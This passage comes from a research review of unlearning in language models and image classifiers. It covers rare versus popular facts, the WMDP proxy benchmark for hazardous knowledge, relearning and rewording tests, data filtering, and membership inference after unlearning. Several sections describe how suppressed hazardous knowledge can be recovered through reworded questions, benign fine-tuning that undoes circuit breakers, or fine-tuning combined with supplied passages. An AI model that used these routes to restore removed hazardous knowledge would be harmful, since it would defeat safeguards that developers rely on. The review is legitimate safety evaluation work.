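| LLaMA, pretrained only | 0.691 → 0.450 | 0.766 → 0.922 | 0.871 → 0.790 | 0.871 → 0.888 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 0.987 → 0.428 | 0.935 → 0.364 | 0.990 → 0.944 | 0.990 → 0.849 |
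| Gemma, pretrained only | 0.515 → 0.472 | 0.698 → 0.429 | 0.445 → 0.643 | 0.445 → 0.533 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.973 → 0.298 | 0.994 → 0.961 | 0.923 → 0.873 | 0.923 → 0.931 |

In the pretrained LLaMA model, unlearning lowered scores only on the rare facts. After fine-tuning, scores on the popular facts fell about as far as those on the rare ones, and removing the popular facts damaged more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with popular facts easier to remove before fine-tuning and much harder afterward. Borisiuk and colleagues write that Gemma shows the same general pattern as LLaMA, but these scores don't support that.

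They interpret the rise from 0.766 to 0.922 as a sign that the pretrained LLaMA model was relearning popular facts. But on their other measure, in which another language model judged whether the answers were correct, accuracy on the same facts fell from 0.915 to 0.793. An answer can contain the right words and still be wrong, for example if it names several places. The pretrained Gemma model's score on kept facts also rose after unlearning, so some of these changes probably reflect the form of the answers rather than the model's knowledge. Even by the judge's ratings, though, the pretrained LLaMA model lost more of its rare facts than its popular ones, with accuracy on rare facts falling from 0.584 to 0.349.

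The model's probabilities are consistent with this. Before unlearning, the pretrained LLaMA model ranked the correct answer about 9th on average among possible next tokens for rare facts and 34th for popular ones. After gradient ascent, the average rank was 230th for rare facts and 42nd for popular ones.

The best support for the hypothesis in these studies comes from a side experiment. When Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all of LLaMA's weights instead of using LoRA, the model scored over 0.99 on both popular and rare city facts. At one learning rate, gradient ascent then reduced the score to 0.008 on popular facts but only to 0.369 on rare ones. Gradient difference reduced it to 0.044 on popular facts and 0.942 on rare ones. However, the results don't include scores on the facts the model was supposed to keep, so unlearning the popular facts may have broken the model as a whole.

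In a smaller test with facts from many subjects, the rare facts again persisted more. After gradient ascent on the LoRA-tuned LLaMA model, popular facts scored 0.461 and rare ones 0.651. The damage to the kept facts was similar for both groups, with scores of 0.736 and 0.729 respectively. However, UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate an adjusted version of its own output, removed more of the rare city facts than of the popular ones, even after fine-tuning. Frequency and fine-tuning therefore can't predict the outcome unless the unlearning method is also known.

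### General knowledge and the wording of training text

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) compared specific facts, such as who directed a film, with commonsense relations, such as what a tool is used for. They found the commonsense relations significantly harder to unlearn from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and gradient ascent and NPO had only limited effect on them. They suggest that commonsense knowledge is more deeply embedded in the weights.

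This fits the idea that widely shared knowledge is hard to remove, but it provides little evidence about rare facts. Dahal and colleagues excluded obscure subjects by requiring at least 12 links to Wikipedia and related sites, because they wanted subjects the models had learned well. Commonsense relations also differ from facts about films in more than frequency. A model can often infer a tool's purpose from other facts about it, and many such questions have several correct answers. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to compare common and rare facts of the same type.

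Models could often still recall even specific facts when asked in a different form. After NPO, LLaMA's ROUGE-L score on direct questions about the forgotten facts fell from 0.93 to 0.37. On reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.79. Results also varied widely between models. After gradient ascent, Mistral 7B scored 0.02 on direct questions about its forgotten facts, while LLaMA still scored 0.77. Differences that large can easily hide or mimic an effect of popularity.

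A fact that appears in many documents usually appears in many wordings, and this variety has its own effect on unlearning, separate from frequency. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, stating each fact either in one sentence or in three paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts by gradient ascent or by a task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts part of the resulting change in weights.

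Each method was run at increasing strength, and the knowledge that remained in the forget set was plotted against the knowledge kept elsewhere. An area of 0.5 under the normalized curve means the model loses both at the same rate, and a larger area means it loses the targeted facts faster. Training on paraphrases gave results as good or better in 44 of 48 comparisons (24 setups, each scored in two ways). Most differences were small. One of the larger ones was for Llama 2, where the area rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

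Krishnan and colleagues' biographies experiment, where extra repetition made facts harder to remove, compared frequent and infrequent facts in the same model. Wu and colleagues compared two models, and in the paraphrased one they gave every fact three training texts instead of one, including the facts it was supposed to keep. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the biographies experiment. It suggests that varied wording makes knowledge easier to separate, but not that a well-documented fact is easier to remove than an obscure one in the same model.

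Facts are harder to unlearn selectively when the training text mixes them. Wu and colleagues trained models on paragraphs that mixed many details of a person's life, then tried to unlearn only some of those details. The area was often close to 0.5, meaning the models lost the other details about as fast as the targeted ones. With the exact training text as the forget set, gradient ascent on Llama 2 gave an area of 0.53. The area rose to 0.66 when the forget set covered everything about certain people, so that no paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph also helped.

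The sewing-machine torque would be difficult for both reasons, because its only source states it once, on a page full of other instructions that the developer may want to keep. Here the difficulty comes from how a rare fact tends to appear in text, so a short question about the same fact, like those UNLamb and DUET use for fine-tuning, removes it. However, all these results come from fine-tuned models, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether they hold for knowledge from pretraining.

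### Separating frequency from other differences

None of the real-world question sets contains facts as rare as the torque. UNLamb's examples of rare facts include the atomic number of hassium, which appears on every modern periodic table, and DUET's include the founder of the food company Welch's. Both benchmarks use only facts that have an entry in a public database, and DUET also drops any question the model couldn't already answer. They therefore compare famous facts with less famous encyclopedia facts, and a trend between those two groups may not continue down to facts that appeared once in the training data. Only an experiment with facts that appear once, ten times and thousands of times could test whether the trend continues.

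Popularity scores are also an imperfect stand-in for frequency. Page views can change long after developers collect a model's training data. DUET adds the Wikipedia link counts of the subject and the answer, so the fact that Cayenne is in France scores 2,445, slightly more than the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, at 2,435. The Cayenne score comes mostly from France's link count. A larger LLaMA model rated the facts' prominence, and its ratings mostly matched the scores, but prominence doesn't show how many documents state a fact. Counting statements of each fact in public training data, including paraphrases, would be a better measure.

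Famous answers create another difficulty, because a model can often guess them. Someone who had forgotten everything about Cayenne might still guess "France" from its French name. Several popular questions may also share an answer, so a method that makes the model less likely to say "France" would lower its score on all of them. That might explain why scores on popular facts sometimes fell so steeply in the fine-tuned models, but the studies didn't test it. Counting documents doesn't solve the guessing problem. The frequent trivia facts for OLMo include that brewing produces beer and that Canada is in North America, both of which a model could infer from other text.

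The best way to make the groups alike is to invent the facts and randomly assign each one a frequency. Krishnan and colleagues did this for their biographies, so their experiment is stronger evidence about frequency than the larger studies of real questions. Its remaining weakness is that it tested a narrow range of frequencies, so it can't show what happens to facts that a model saw only a few times.

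A more decisive experiment would insert invented facts into ordinary pretraining text, some only once and others up to several thousand times, and would not teach them again before unlearning. It would also train a reference model without the facts and unlearn each frequency group at many strengths. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues already provide much of this setup.

Researchers would still have to account for differences in how well the model knew each fact before unlearning. If they test all the facts that appeared once in training, most of those that seem forgotten may never have been learned. If they test only the ones the model recalls confidently, they select unusual cases, such as facts that happened to appear near the end of training. They could separate these effects by recording when each fact appeared and comparing rare and frequent facts that last appeared at the same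 point and that the model initially recalled with the same confidence.

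## Experiments on removing and recovering hazardous knowledge

The experiments on popularity used harmless facts, such as capitals and company founders. Researchers who study hazardous knowledge can't safely publish the facts they most want to remove from a model, so they use less sensitive stand-ins. Several groups have also checked whether the knowledge returns after unlearning.

### A benchmark made of stand-ins

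Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a widely used set of four-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, which add up to 3,668. One version of the paper by Li and colleagues gives a total of 4,157. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

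Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels. The first is general science, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The most dangerous level consists of instructions that would directly help someone build a weapon. The benchmark excludes these, along with anything subject to export controls. Its questions cover the level in between, which is knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Some of the biology questions involve information that an unskilled person could easily find online.

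The benchmark therefore omits many of the details that matter most here. Li and colleagues expect that unlearning the middle level will also remove much of the most dangerous level. That is plausible for general understanding of a subject, but if a model has stored an obscure detail separately, as the theory of memorization suggests, it could lose its general knowledge of the subject and keep the detail. WMDP can't show whether this happens because it has no questions about the most dangerous details.

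WMDP also groups its questions by field, not by how often training text states the answers. If a model's score falls from 60 to 30 percent, it may have lost mostly common facts, mostly rare ones or some of each. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count how often the model's training data states each answer, much as Krishnan and colleagues did for capitals. Without such a count, an overall WMDP score is not evidence about whether rare hazardous facts are harder to unlearn.

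The scores are also hard to interpret because a model can often guess the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when given the options without the question. A model could therefore score well above 25 percent without the relevant knowledge, and an unlearning method could lower the score just by making the model worse at using such clues.

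Some scores reported under the WMDP name don't measure hazardous knowledge. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a score of 14.2 on an auxiliary WMDP task about economics, where lower means more forgetting. If this is plain accuracy on four-choice questions, it is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may then have learned to avoid the correct answers, which it could do only if it still had the information needed to identify them.

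### Different questions about the same fact

A differently worded question can sometimes bring back an unlearned fact. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. A direct question might ask how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart. An indirect one asks the same about "the disaster of January 1986", so the model has to identify the event. The researchers counted a fact as forgotten only if none of the wordings they tried produced the answer.

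Before unlearning, the model correctly answered direct questions about 92 percent of the facts. After RMU, the method that Li and colleagues developed for hazardous knowledge, it did so for 4 percent, or one fact out of 25. When Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions, the figure rose to 80 percent, and it reached 100 percent when they added reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the event.

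RMU seems to have responded partly to the name "Challenger". The model also lost all the tested facts about the *Challenger* shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster. When asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, it repeated the word "Answer". This fits the analysis that Barez and colleagues cite, in which RMU mostly injects noise when the model detects a forbidden context.

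Not every method failed in this way. After NPO, the model could still recall 16 percent of the facts when asked directly and 96 percent across all the question types. When Peleg and colleagues used training questions that marked the boundary between forgotten and retained knowledge more carefully, the figure across all question types fell to 12 percent for NPO but stayed at 100 percent for RMU. Their own method, which trains the model to decline such questions, reduced it to zero.

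The disaster is famous, so a questioner can refer to it in many ways without naming it. They have fewer indirect ways to refer to a fact from a single document, because the model knows less about its subject.

### What a recovery test measures

Testing more questions can't rule out that another wording would succeed. A recovery test takes a different approach, which is to train the unlearned model a little further and measure its knowledge again. Let $A_U(t)$ be the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten material after $t$ steps of further training, and $A_R(t)$ the accuracy of the retrained reference after the same training. The evidence that some trace survived is the gap

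$$A_U(t) - A_R(t).$$

At $t = 0$ this is an ordinary behavioral comparison. If the gap starts small and then widens, unlearning had hidden knowledge that further training recovered.

The choice of further training data matters. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) trains the model on the forgotten material itself and records how quickly the model relearns it, but this teaches the model the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline, so the number of steps alone can't show whether the information was hidden or gone. A method that only slowed further training would also appear to have removed knowledge.

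### Retraining on unrelated facts

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some facts and testing others. They use a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949 instead, a model that had completely lost the fact should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal requires

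$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

meaning that the final weights carry no information about the answer.

The researchers can't compute this quantity directly, so they estimate it experimentally. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They apply an unlearning method to these facts and split them at random into five groups of 157, then retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Learning one event's year doesn't help the model infer another's, but retraining may undo a general tendency to withhold such answers. If accuracy on the fifth group rises sharply, the model must have kept those facts.

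Deeb and Roger applied this test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Besides the years, they used academic questions from MMLU, split by subject, and a reduced version of WMDP. They had to reduce WMDP because some of its questions test skills or rely on the same piece of information as other questions. They measured the

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

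For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 percent. When RMU was made strong enough that the model lost much of its other knowledge, retraining still brought back much of what the model had supposedly forgotten about the years.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60 percent on four-choice questions and the unlearned one scores 52.8 percent after retraining. The recovery rate is 88 percent, but the unlearned model has recovered only about 79 percent of the original's margin over guessing, which would still be most of the knowledge.

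To check that the test can detect hidden information, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained some. They taught it random birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by updating only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from about 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83 percent.

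The results differed when the researchers taught a model random birthdays and then applied ordinary unlearning. The recovery rate remained high after RMU but was below 35 percent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining, so those last two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays.

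How recently the model learned the birthdays seems to explain this result better than how isolated they are. The model had learned them from fine-tuning just before unlearning, as with many of the rare facts in UNLamb, and Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. The years of historical events are also nearly impossible to infer from one another, yet the model recovered them. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of recency and isolation.

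### Why the test suits isolated facts

The design works only if the model can't infer the tested facts from the retraining data or from other information it retains. The sewing-machine torque would meet this condition, so researchers could retrain a model on the torques of other machines and test whether it again outputs the correct torque for the sewing machine.

The test is much less useful for a fact like the capital of France, which a model could infer again from what it still knows about the country. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, where learning any part helps a model learn the others.

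Some common facts are arbitrary enough for the test to work. Thousands of documents may give the year of a famous event, yet no one could deduce that year from general principles. If the year returns after unlearning, the information was still in the model, so unlearning has failed by the safety standard. It hasn't necessarily failed by the data-deletion standard, because a reference model retrained without a few of those documents would also know the year.

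Poor recovery is weaker evidence that facts were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. This is a particular concern for rare facts, which a model may have stored one by one. Their experiment with hidden birthdays is somewhat reassuring, since the model had learned to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. But they are unsure how well that result carries over to facts hidden in less artificial ways.

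### Unusual images that return

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested recovery in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain as a reference. In one experiment, they made a network unlearn 500 images, a tenth of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10. They then trained it further on only the retain set, which excludes those images.

After unlearning, the network classified about 50 percent of the forgotten images correctly, but further training on the retain set raised this to nearly 100 percent. The retrained reference network stayed at 50 percent, so the retained images were not enough to teach the missing labels. The unlearned network must have kept something specific to the forgotten images. The effect appeared with many unlearning methods.

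These forgotten pictures were all atypical examples of their class. When Siddiqui and colleagues unlearned typical pictures instead, the unlearned networks behaved much like the reference network. This matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that, after unlearning with SalUn, accuracy on weakly memorized images rose again during later training. A reference network also labels such images correctly, so the recovered accuracy isn't a sign of incomplete deletion.

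This is the clearest support so far for the hypothesis that rare knowledge is easier to recover after unlearning. Unusual examples left a trace that survived unlearning and came back during ordinary training. Typical examples may leave such a trace too, but this test can't detect it for a single typical picture, because a network can classify that picture correctly whether or not it has seen it.

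The traces tended to survive when unlearning had barely moved the network's weights. Siddiqui and colleagues could predict how well a method would resist recovery from the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and from whether the network still performed well at points on the straight line between the two. The methods they designed to push the weights further from their starting point were much more resistant to recovery.

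Language models have a related weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that doesn't include it, whereas a retrained model ideally would not. A developer who uses unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge and then continues ordinary training could therefore accidentally restore some of it.

### Leaving the documents out of training

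If unlearning often leaves recoverable traces, a developer could instead remove the hazardous documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers related to the WMDP biology questions. This stage flagged about 8.4 percent of the web documents. A small text classifier then checked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless went back into the training data. Even when the researchers used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required for training.

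The researchers compared a strong filter, which removed everything that the blocklist flagged, with a weak one that added the classifier in the final phase. They gave all models the same total amount of training. To reduce lucky guessing, they dropped the 405 biology questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability after the question, without showing it the options together. Guessing would score 25 percent on both tests.

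| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Filtering reduced the model's score to about chance when the prompt left out the answer options, and roughly halved the score's margin over chance when the prompt included them. The remaining margin may come from general biology knowledge or from clues in the wording of the options. Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability. But the unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable to begin with, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it got about half of the original biology questions right.

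The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect an attacker's main obstacle to be collecting good training material.

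The contrast was sharpest when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text, but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology. A filtered model resembles the retrained reference for a forget set made up of all the removed documents, so this matches the pattern that Siddiqui and colleagues saw in images, where harmless training revived suppressed knowledge but not knowledge the model had never acquired.

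Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the subject, but this didn't reliably improve on filtering alone.

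O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as using toxic language. If they are right, filtering should suit rare facts especially well, as long as the filter finds the documents that contain them.

### Documents that the filter misses

In tests, the blocklist caught about 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch. The table shows what a 2 percent miss rate would mean for individual facts if the filter missed documents at random.

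| Documents stating the fact | Expected number missed | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 200 | about 100% |

On these assumptions, filtering is much more effective against rare facts than common ones. A very common fact would still appear in 200 documents, which could be enough for the model to learn it, while a fact from a single document would usually disappear. But among 1,000 such single-document facts, about 20 would remain in the training data. If the model learned one in five of those, it would learn four rare facts, which an average score would be unlikely to reveal.

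A real filter misses some kinds of documents more often than others. A filter for sewing-machine repair might miss the manual because a poor scan had garbled the technical terms, or because the torque appeared in a table with few words around it. A filter that searches for a topic's usual terms is more likely to miss documents with unusual wording, and some rare facts appear only in such documents.

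The tests can't measure how often this happens. Many of the test documents were papers, or rewritten versions of papers, from the same collection as those used to build the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues added web documents to make the test more varied, but took them from those the blocklist had already flagged. The 98 percent figure therefore provides little information about relevant web pages with fewer than two of the listed terms.

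A broader blocklist would catch more hazardous documents but also remove more harmless ones. Even with the existing blocklist, roughly half of the documents flagged in the tests were harmless. The classifier returns many of these to the training data, but it may also return some hazardous ones.

A developer could also confine hazardous knowledge to a reserved group of weights instead of excluding it from training. Flagged documents would change only those weights, which the developer would delete after training. If the flagging missed a similar document, the model might still store its content mostly in the reserved weights. This would be less likely to work for a rare fact in an unusual document, because the model might process that document like ordinary text.

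Documents that a filter misses probably matter more for larger models. In the Hubble experiments, larger models memorized text after fewer appearances, so a filter that is good enough for a 6.9-billion-parameter model may miss too many documents for a frontier model.

### Knowledge that a model can work out

Even a perfect filter removes only facts that documents state explicitly. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can infer hidden structure from separate pieces of training data and describe it in words. A model might therefore be able to state a fact that none of its training documents contains.

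Suppose a developer removes the sewing-machine manual, but a parts catalog gives the size and material of the needle-clamp screw, and an engineering handbook lists a standard torque for such screws. A capable model could infer the torque of 1.7 newton-meters from these two documents if the manufacturer followed the standard, but it couldn't do so reliably if the manufacturer chose the figure by trial and error.

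A fact's rarity therefore doesn't determine whether a model can infer it. The torque appears in only one document in both versions of the example, but removing the manual is enough only in the second. In the first, the developer would also have to remove the catalog or the handbook, which are useful for many other purposes, or else train the model to withhold the answer.

The same problem arises with skills. Yoon and colleagues use the term *derived capability* for an ability that a model gained from the forget set and can apply beyond the examples in it. They describe a model trained without permission on worked solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, it might fail on those problems but keep the better reasoning it learned from them. A test that used only the original problems would miss this. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on new problems and comparing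 its results with those of the retrained reference, since the unlearned model should lack the ability if the reference does.

By this standard, an unlearned model may keep any ability that the remaining data would have given it. Developers who want the model to lack that ability regardless are setting a policy about its behavior, and deleting particular documents can't guarantee that the model will comply with it.

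Developers can use a filtered model to help tell whether a hazardous detail can be inferred without the documents that state it. If the model gives the detail more often than guessing would explain, it either inferred the detail or learned it from a document that the filter missed, and the developers would have to search the training data to find out which. If the model can't give the detail, this is some evidence that removing the source documents is enough. But this evidence applies only to models of similar ability, because a more capable model might infer the detail.

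## What membership inference shows after unlearning

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. Privacy researchers developed it as an attack. Unlearning researchers use it as a check, because an example that a model has correctly unlearned should be indistinguishable from one it never saw. The check tests for training on particular examples rather than knowledge of facts, so it would indicate whether the model trained on the sewing-machine manual, but not whether the model can state the torque.

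In experiments of this kind, rare examples have leaked more than ordinary ones both before and after unlearning. In many of the comparisons, unlearning reduced their leakage about as much as it did for ordinary examples, or more. Their higher leakage after unlearning therefore does not by itself show that they are harder to unlearn.

### From one threshold to a separate test for each example

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest attack guesses that any text with a loss below a chosen threshold was in the training data. This wrongly flags unseen text that is easy to predict. One variant divides the loss by the text's size after compression with a standard program, zlib, because repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20 percent, because unseen text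 tends to contain more tokens with a very low probability under the model.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is much stronger and requires much more compute. For each example, the attacker trains two groups of comparison models, one with the example and one without it, then checks which group the target model's output resembles more. The memorization score also compares models trained with and without an example, so examples with high scores are easy to identify before unlearning.

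Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to unlearning. In their version, the models in the first group train on the example and then unlearn it. If a model gives the correct label a probability of $w$, the attack uses the rescaled value $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. It fits a bell curve to the values in each group, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ for the unlearned models and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ for those that never saw the example. If the target model's value is $o$, the estimated probability that it trained on the example is

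$$\frac{N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+N(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)},$$

where $N$ is the height of the bell curve at $o$. If unlearning matched retraining perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the answer would be one-half for every example.

Suppose classifiers typically give the correct label of an odd picture of a frog a probability of 10 percent if they never trained on it and 60 percent if they trained on it and then unlearned it. If a target model gives the label 50 percent and both curves have a variance of 1, the formula gives a 91 percent chance that the model trained on the picture. For a typical picture of a frog, both groups of classifiers give the correct label about 97 percent, so the attack does no better than chance.

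An attack that uses one probability threshold for all pictures, say 90 percent, would classify the odd frog as unseen and the typical frog as a training example, whether or not the model was trained on them. It misses what remains of the odd picture because it compares that picture with easier ones. It also misses overforgetting. If unlearning lowered the odd frog's probability to 0.1 percent, unlearning would look completely successful under the single threshold, while the per-example attack would detect that the probability is far too low for a model that had never seen the picture.

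### Hayes and colleagues' image classifiers

To run this attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They made each classifier unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these as comparison models and half as targets. For each image in the class, the attack used 128 comparison models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

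They compared this with the best of the common attacks, which applies the same rule to every image. The common attack learns its rule from some of the target model's own outputs, an advantage the per-example attack didn't have.

Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two unlearning methods then reduced the common attack's accuracy to below 55 percent. One was SCRUB, which trains a network to depart from its original predictions on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set. The other continues training on the retain set while pushing many weights toward zero. The per-example attack's margin over guessing was two to three times as large, so a score of 55 percent on the common attack would correspond to roughly 60 to 65 percent on the per-example attack.

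The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the one that takes less compute may be good enough for choosing between methods. But it makes all of them look better than they are.

Exposure also varied widely between images. Every method made some forget images easier to identify than before unlearning. Many retained images also became more exposed, and after gradient difference nearly 70 percent of retained images did. Hayes and colleagues suggest this happens because such methods keep training on the retain set and so overfit it.

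Chance also affected individual results. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models unlearn the same image, varying only the order of the training data. The attack usually identified the image as training data with high confidence, but it wrongly classified the image as unseen for ten of the models. A single unlearned model can therefore pass a test on a single example by luck.

This experiment doesn't show that atypical images are harder to unlearn, because Hayes and colleagues didn't sort the images by memorization score.

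### Random strings and private details

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 extra items: 100 random strings, 100 private details such as a named person's salary, and 100 false or harmful answers. After 15 passes through the data, the model could complete all the extra items from memory. The researchers then had the model unlearn one kind of extra item at a time, using either gradient ascent or further training on the other data.

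The per-example attack remained about 80 percent accurate or better on private details and false answers throughout unlearning. The common attack was much less accurate, so someone relying on it could have wrongly concluded that unlearning had worked.

The results were different for the random strings. After two passes of further training on the other data, the unlearned models closely resembled models that had never seen the strings. With more training, they gave the strings less probability than the models that had never seen them, and the attack became accurate again.

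Random strings were quicker to unlearn than natural sentences, although no one could infer them from other data. Baluta and colleagues found the reverse in their translation model, where random strings took more steps of gradient ascent to unlearn. Arbitrary content doesn't seem consistently harder or easier to unlearn.

Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent the overshoot by dropping each string from unlearning once its probability fell below the average for models that had never seen it. Many strings kept becoming less likely after they were dropped, probably because the model was learning to assign a low probability to any random string. The attack was still more than 75 percent accurate. A developer who unlearns a list of torque figures might have the same problem. The model could learn to avoid torque figures in general, leaving the probability of each one higher or lower, by varying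 amounts, than in models that had never seen it.

### Emails with a rare area code

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rarity directly in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. They are a different team from the one that built the Hubble models. They used emails from the Enron Corporation, in which Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, appears once.

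They compared three forget sets. The first contained random emails with phone numbers. The second contained the same emails with each area code changed to 484, so any difference between these two sets must come from the code. The third contained real emails with the rarest codes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 50,000, with 1 percent of the emails in the forget set. They also trained a reference without the forget set, and measured leakage as

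$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Each AUC measures how well an attack separates the forget set from unseen test emails. A PrivLeak of zero means the attack does equally well against both models. A positive value suggests the model has forgotten too little, and a negative value suggests it has forgotten too much.

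In most combinations of unlearning method, attack, dataset and model, the rare emails leaked at least 20 percent more than the random ones. Wei and colleagues rightly conclude that tests on random forget sets underestimate the risk that remains after unlearning for people with unusual data, such as a rare area code.

The original model already leaked more about the rare emails, so higher leakage after unlearning does not by itself show that they resist unlearning. The table shows PrivLeak for GPT-2 under the loss attack, with the reduction from the original model in brackets.

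| Method | Random emails | Same emails, code changed to 484 | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 (53%) | 0.140 (51%) | 0.127 (63%) |
| Random relabeling | 0.118 (38%) | 0.191 (33%) | 0.210 (38%) |
| SCRUB | 0.167 (12%) | 0.251 (11%) | 0.321 (6%) |
| Gradient difference | 0.183 (4%) | 0.271 (4%) | 0.327 (4%) |
| Retraining the last three layers | 0.027 (86%) | 0.080 (72%) | 0.124 (64%) |

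Gradient ascent removed about the same share of the leakage from the altered emails as from the random ones, and a larger share from the real rare emails. The Min-K% attack shows a similar pattern, with reductions of 50, 46 and 67 percent respectively. This matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that memorized images moved further during unlearning but usually still ended further from the reference.

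The main exception in the table is retraining the last three layers, which removed a smaller share of the leakage from rare emails. This would make sense if the earlier layers, which the method doesn't change, hold much of what the model memorized, as Feldman and Zhang's experiment with image classifiers suggests. But the method also made the model worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on test emails, where lower is better, rose from 12.7 to 23.6.

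### Leakage that comes from the reference

The altered emails have a higher PrivLeak than the random ones because a model that never trained on them predicts them less well. Against the original GPT-2 model, the loss attack had nearly the same AUC on the random emails (0.533) as on the altered ones (0.531). Against the retrained reference, its AUC was 0.448 on the random emails and 0.414 on the altered ones. The original model had more to learn from the altered emails, as the theory of memorization would predict, but this doesn't show that they are difficult to remove.

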